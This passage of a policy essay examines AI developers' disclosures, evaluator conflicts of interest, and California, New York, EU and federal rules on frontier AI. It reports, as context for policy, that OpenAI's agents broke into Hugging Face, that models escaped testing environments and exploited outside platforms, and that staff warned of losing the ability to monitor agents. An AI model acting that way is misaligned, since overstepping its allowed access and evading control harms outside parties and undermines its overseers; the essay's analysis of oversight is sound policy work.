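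KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR declined to comment. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers' published letter says they had coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts. If so, OpenAI's leaders knew about at least some of the conversations, but they may not have known everything the researchers shared.

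Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, so its silence doesn't show whether it has a good case. The three researchers have given more specific accounts, but they have an obvious interest in their own version. Someone independent could settle much of this by reading the investigation file and stating publicly whether the policies were clear beforehand and whether OpenAI enforced them equally against other staff.

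The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thinks only "costly or otherwise credible signals" would convince staff that they can speak freely. OpenAI did sign agreements with four assessors in November, so it has not used the dismissals to abandon outside assessment. Writing clear rules for staff would be a further test, which OpenAI could easily pass if its account is true.

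### What evaluators and forecasters owe

Evaluators ask companies to be open but have sometimes failed to be open themselves. In November 2024 Epoch AI released its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. Existing models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only after that announcement.

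Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking. It had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

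Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch said OpenAI might have got a different result by using more computing power or a different selection of problems. The harm was that readers mistook the test for an independent one, when OpenAI had paid for it and seen most of the answers. Readers might have believed the result even if they had known this, but they had no chance to take it into account.

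Wan and colleagues handled a similar problem better. They disclose on the first page of their index that Kevin Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies they scored. They add that the scores were final before he started and that a colleague reviewed his contributions, so readers can decide whether that is enough.

Forecasters have the same duty to disclose their ties to developers. A model with every equation published can still mislead readers if the forecasters don't mention that a developer funds them, that they own its shares, or that they have promised to keep some of its information private. Promises of secrecy are especially important to disclose because they can prevent a forecaster from explaining why a predicted date changed. Epoch's experience suggests agreeing on what can be disclosed before signing a contract, because afterwards the company can require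 the evaluator to stay silent.

### Why warnings sound like advertising

In the week that OpenAI published its six incidents, Anthropic disclosed that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. That means Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, and a person mainly reviews it. Scripps News reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any time. Anthropic presented these figures as a reason for more scrutiny, but an investor could also see them as a reason to buy shares, which Anthropic filed to sell the following month.

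Developers who warn that AI is dangerously powerful attract suspicion because they are also telling customers that it is powerful. Calls for regulation attract similar suspicion, as Amodei found in September. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes growing public scepticism about "safety-washing", in which a company uses talk of safety to improve its image.

How much to discount a warning depends on how likely the company would be to give it if the danger were not real. Say a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 20%, and thinks the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention. After the warning, the chance is

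(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

A company's warning about danger should change a reader's view a little, because a motive to say something does not make it false. Dismissing everything a company says about danger is a mistake, and so is believing all of it. Companies do not always exaggerate, either. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A company may have reasons to sound impressive to investors and unalarming in a document about its own safety thresholds, so readers need to ask in which direction each statement is likely to be biased.

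#### What a believable warning would cost

A warning becomes stronger evidence when a company would not give it insincerely. Let g be what a company gains from people believing its warning, for example in sales or favourable laws. Let b be the further value that a sincere company places on preventing the harm, and c the cost of giving the warning in a particular form. An insincere company stays silent if c is greater than g, and a sincere one still speaks if c is less than g + b. The warning separates them only when

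g < c < g + b

If the publicity is worth $100 million and a sincere company values preventing the harm at another $400 million, the warning must cost between $100 million and $500 million for only a sincere company to give it. A blog post costs almost nothing, but withholding a profitable model for several months could cost enough. If a company would withhold the model 30% of the time when the danger was real and 3% of the time when it was not, the reader in the earlier example who sees it do so should raise their estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 71%.

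The training pauses of autumn 2026 were costly in this sense, but they lasted only weeks, and outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they had given up. Pauses may also increase public trust. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an August survey in which 55% of 1,000 US adults said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of daily users. The respondents were an online sample that may not represent the country, and they were predicting their own reactions. Even so, a company that wants people to believe its warnings would do well to slow down in a way an outside assessor can confirm.

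A company can also make its disclosures more credible by giving up control over them. Polling cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that Americans prefer assessments by independent experts to companies' own assessments, and even to government testing. A company that lets an assessor publish whatever it finds cannot suppress bad results, which makes the good ones more credible. A dated prediction has a similar but smaller effect, because the company risks being publicly wrong. OpenAI risked ridicule by setting a target date for an AI research intern, but it would have risked more if it had defined the term in advance.

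Individuals can give up more than companies do, relative to what they have. An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September drew lawmakers' attention partly because people could see that the researcher had left a valuable job to give a warning. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed July's open letter asking for a slower pace, but they gave up much less by signing. If staff now believe that talking to outsiders can end their careers, those who still do it will be easier to believe, but there will be fewer of them.

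## How disclosure shapes law and policy

Governments have made some voluntary disclosure a legal duty and have begun to protect employees who report dangers. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has a code that companies can choose to sign. All three include provisions on how companies use their own models. But their purpose is to control catastrophic risk, not to track AI progress, so a developer in California can obey the law without disclosing how fast its AI is improving.

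### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only cases where the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

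A developer must also publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others. This duty doesn't apply to models that stay inside the company, but the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and the public cannot request them under the state's records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries.

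Developers largely decide what the summaries cover, and the law does not require a forecast. If a company doubled its pace of research but concluded that its models still could not escape its control, it could report that conclusion without mentioning the faster pace.

The threshold may also exclude many current models. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. If he included all the computing power the law counts, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, SB 53 does not treat most of those models as frontier models. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions.

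SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the law would probably require a report only if their behaviour fits that exception.

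Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped requirements that companies publish their risk assessments for internal models and undergo independent audits from 2030, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

### Which whistleblowers the law protects

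Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a *covered employee* for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

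If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

How much this would help someone in Tomek Korbak's position depends on why OpenAI dismissed him. This part of the law would not cover conversations with METR, which is not a protected recipient. It might cover his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, if he gave them to someone with authority over him and had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a danger of the required kind. Journalists and independent researchers are not protected recipients either, so the law does more to inform officials than to inform the public.

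*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who is protected, for example by excluding contractors. An engineer who doesn't work on safety but discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. This is a serious gap because much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

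### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that this version uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53. The amended law also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

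Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will report safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Charnock and colleagues also list the act among the laws that call for private reports on internal use. New York may eventually require more than California, because a new office in the department can write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

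The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which details of internal use a company should disclose.

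The Code is the only one of the three that clearly calls for forecasts. In their safety frameworks, companies estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and explain their assumptions. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so an estimate could cover that ability.

| Rule | Who receives the reports | What stays confidential | Internal progress and forecasts |
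|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use; individual incident reports | No duty to report either |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | New York's Department of Financial Services | Reports on internal use | Much as in California, unless the new office adds rules |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The EU's AI Office | Full model reports | How the company uses a model to develop others; estimated dates for higher risk tiers |

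#### Whether the AI Act covers internal models

A company might argue that it has no obligations under EU law for a model it never releases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats this as an open question and sets out the arguments on each side.

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for their own use. It also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, so it might cover a company whose unreleased model in San Francisco writes code for a product sold in France.

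However, the Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product and do not affect people's rights.

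The research exemption applies more clearly to a laboratory experiment than to a model that generates training data for next year's commercial chatbot. The more a company relies on an internal model to build its products, the harder it is to call the work purely scientific or inessential to those products. But the exemption for development before release could still cover much of that work, in which case regulators would learn about some models very late. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

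### Why California started with reporting

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues published their recommendations in June 2025, without endorsing any particular bill. They argued that the state knew too little about AI to write detailed rules but should not wait for harm before acting. Governments can often require randomised trials in medicine, but the science of testing AI was too immature for that. The state would therefore also have to use simulations, historical comparisons and expert analysis, and adopt policies that produce better evidence.

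Bommasani and colleagues found from the history of consumer products and energy that governments could use an industry's knowledge but needed independent ways to check its claims. They called their resulting approach to AI "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems and safety practices, since they have most of the expertise. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harm would then show whether the companies were right.

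Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime.

That is a good argument for reporting duties, but SB 53 is much better at collecting companies' claims than at checking them. The legislature dropped the audits, and the law lacks the safe harbour for outside evaluators that the academics had recommended. As a result, an official who doubts a company's summary has no evaluator to send. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

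#### The November 2026 proposals

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they regulate who may audit AI but don't require any developer to be audited. On 18 November his government recommended going further, with mandatory standards, independent oversight at every stage of a model's development, and power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

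The recommendations would also make companies disclose something close to their internal progress. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AIs that do AI research. The state could cap that share. Independent evaluators would have full access, and the state would see their findings without redactions. Companies would have two days instead of 15 to report most incidents. They would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, which should cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

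Wiblin supports the plan but warns that companies could relabel their work. If AIs doing AI research used 30% of a company's computing power, the company could reclassify a third of this as product testing, report 20%, and comply with a 25% cap without reducing this research.

A California law might also come too late. One passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could bring it into force immediately with a two-thirds vote, or pass it in a special session so that it took effect about three months after the session ended. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the first quarterly report under the normal timetable would arrive after AI could already replace a company's human researchers. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to act on the plan, but he did not mention the cap when he listed the parts he welcomed.

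### What the federal proposals would reveal

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could arrange evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much they would reveal about developers' internal progress.

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on reporting. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) describes an earlier version, under which developers would publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The version Representative Lori Trahan released in November adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Developers' risk reports could therefore cover the pace of AI research, though the bill sets no binding safety standards.

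Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would presumably learn a great deal about any model a company wanted to sell. But because the requirement applies at release, the regulator would learn less about models that stay inside a company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. Of the three, it would give officials the most direct view of internal progress, and a company could not withdraw as it can from a voluntary arrangement. But the public would see only what the government chose to publish. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

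President Trump would probably veto any of these measures, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after November's elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress might win majorities that large, but he is less hopeful about stronger rules.

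### Disclosure to investors

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that tells investors about the business and its risks. The statement must include material facts, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November 2026 to say that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in its current models.

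This was a company's formal public statement about where its research was heading, which SB 53 does not require. It also carried more legal risk than an essay by the chief executive. US law usually protects companies that make forecasts with suitable warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection.

The sums are also much larger. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, so news that lowered the price by 1% would cost shareholders $13 billion, 13,000 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53. Investors could recover only part of such a loss, and only if they won in court. Still, a company's lawyers have good reason to take an omission from an S-1 more seriously than one from a summary for the Office of Emergency Services.

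But securities law protects investors, who don't always need the information that matters for safety. If a model deceived its testers and the company fixed the problem cheaply, safety researchers would want the details, but a court might consider them immaterial to the share price. The S-1 also did not quantify the speed-up, and readers could not check the expected progress on which Anthropic based its statement. Developers that have not sold shares to the public have no comparable duty to file an S-1.

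### Whether disclosure has changed decisions

Officials can read a report, hold a hearing on it and then do what they would have done anyway. They may cite evidence to support a decision they have already made. A disclosure probably influenced a decision if the officials say so, or if its wording or ideas appear in the final law. If the disclosure merely came before the decision, both may have had the same cause.

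| Disclosure or forecast | What came afterwards | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| The California Report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | The bill's sponsor and the law itself both cite it |
| Safety frameworks that companies published voluntarily | SB 53's duty to publish one | The law's findings describe the practice and call it inconsistent |
| Reports of AI escaping tests, 2026 | California's November proposals | The governor's office gives the incidents as a reason |
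| METR's Senate testimony, September 2026 | New federal proposals, November and December | Timing and subject |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's amended S-1, 10 November | Timing and subject |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A remark by JD Vance, May 2025 | He appears to have read it, but no decision is known to have followed |

The California Report influenced SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the bill's new provisions draw on the report. One of the law's findings, that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", repeats a phrase from the report. Companies' own practices also shaped the law. Many developers already published system cards, and the law lets them meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card.

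The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments or exploited outside platforms. Disclosure of those incidents, by companies and by the people who caught them, therefore probably contributed to the November proposals. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled cannot have prompted the project, because Newsom ordered the work on 18 September and the finding came out only 13 days before the proposals. It may still have affected what the experts wrote about automated research.

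Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that METR's finding sharply raised fears of an AI catastrophe. They also describe the revised FRONTIER Act, with its new category for recursive self-improvement, and calls in Congress to ban such systems. The finding very likely influenced at least some of this, but lawmakers had other reasons to act. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

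METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face break-in, similar behaviour at other companies, and how to anticipate future incidents. METR could describe the break-in in such detail because OpenAI had given outside investigators access. This is good evidence that outside access helps inform legislators, but not evidence that the testimony changed a bill or a vote.

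There is less evidence that *AI 2027* shaped policy. In May 2025, Vice President Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. A published forecast can evidently reach the White House, but Vance's answer reflected the fear of a race more than Kokotajlo's case for slowing down. Sixteen months later, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

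#### Calls for a subpoena

Congress could also demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Zvi endorsed the suggestion and wants legislators to see METR's full report.

Democrats will control the committees from January, and several have promised to investigate AI companies. On election night, Senator Ed Markey joked about the forests they would need to plant for all the subpoenas, in response to a call for televised trials of technology executives rather than a request for METR's report.

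A subpoena would let legislators judge evidence that they now have to take on trust, and a committee could read it in private. But a company that expects a subpoena may show its next evaluator less. Anthropic shared more with METR than it would publish because it could control what became public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in could also make developers less willing to share information, though Hugging Face knew about the attack whether or not OpenAI disclosed it. A law that gives officials regular access would avoid this problem because companies could not withdraw that access.

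### When reporting replaces stronger rules

Supporters of reporting duties often present them as a first step. Peter Wildeford told Transformer in 2025 that these duties give outsiders what they need to judge whether companies are telling the truth, without prescribing what companies do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

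State legislation partly supports this. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, although California had dropped its own audit requirement to get SB 53 passed. California proposed mandatory oversight less than 14 months after signing a reporting law.

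A reporting law can also take the place of stronger regulation. Once legislators have passed one, they can tell voters they have dealt with AI, and companies can point to their compliance when anyone asks for more. The danger is greatest when a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. On a smaller scale, SB 53 similarly blocks California's cities and counties from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

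The history of SB 53 does not settle whether a reporting law blocks stronger rules. The realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law at all, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only a year earlier and even SB 53 had to drop its audits. Still, a stronger bill might have passed if the reporting law had not been available as a compromise. The choice is different in late 2026, when the state is proposing much stronger rules. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, which removes the most direct way for a reporting duty to block them.

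A reporting requirement is more likely to lead to action if legislators decide in advance how they will respond to what companies report. SB 53 requires developers to submit summaries but does not specify which findings would lead the state to act. Under California's November plan, the state could cap the same share of computing power that companies report each quarter.
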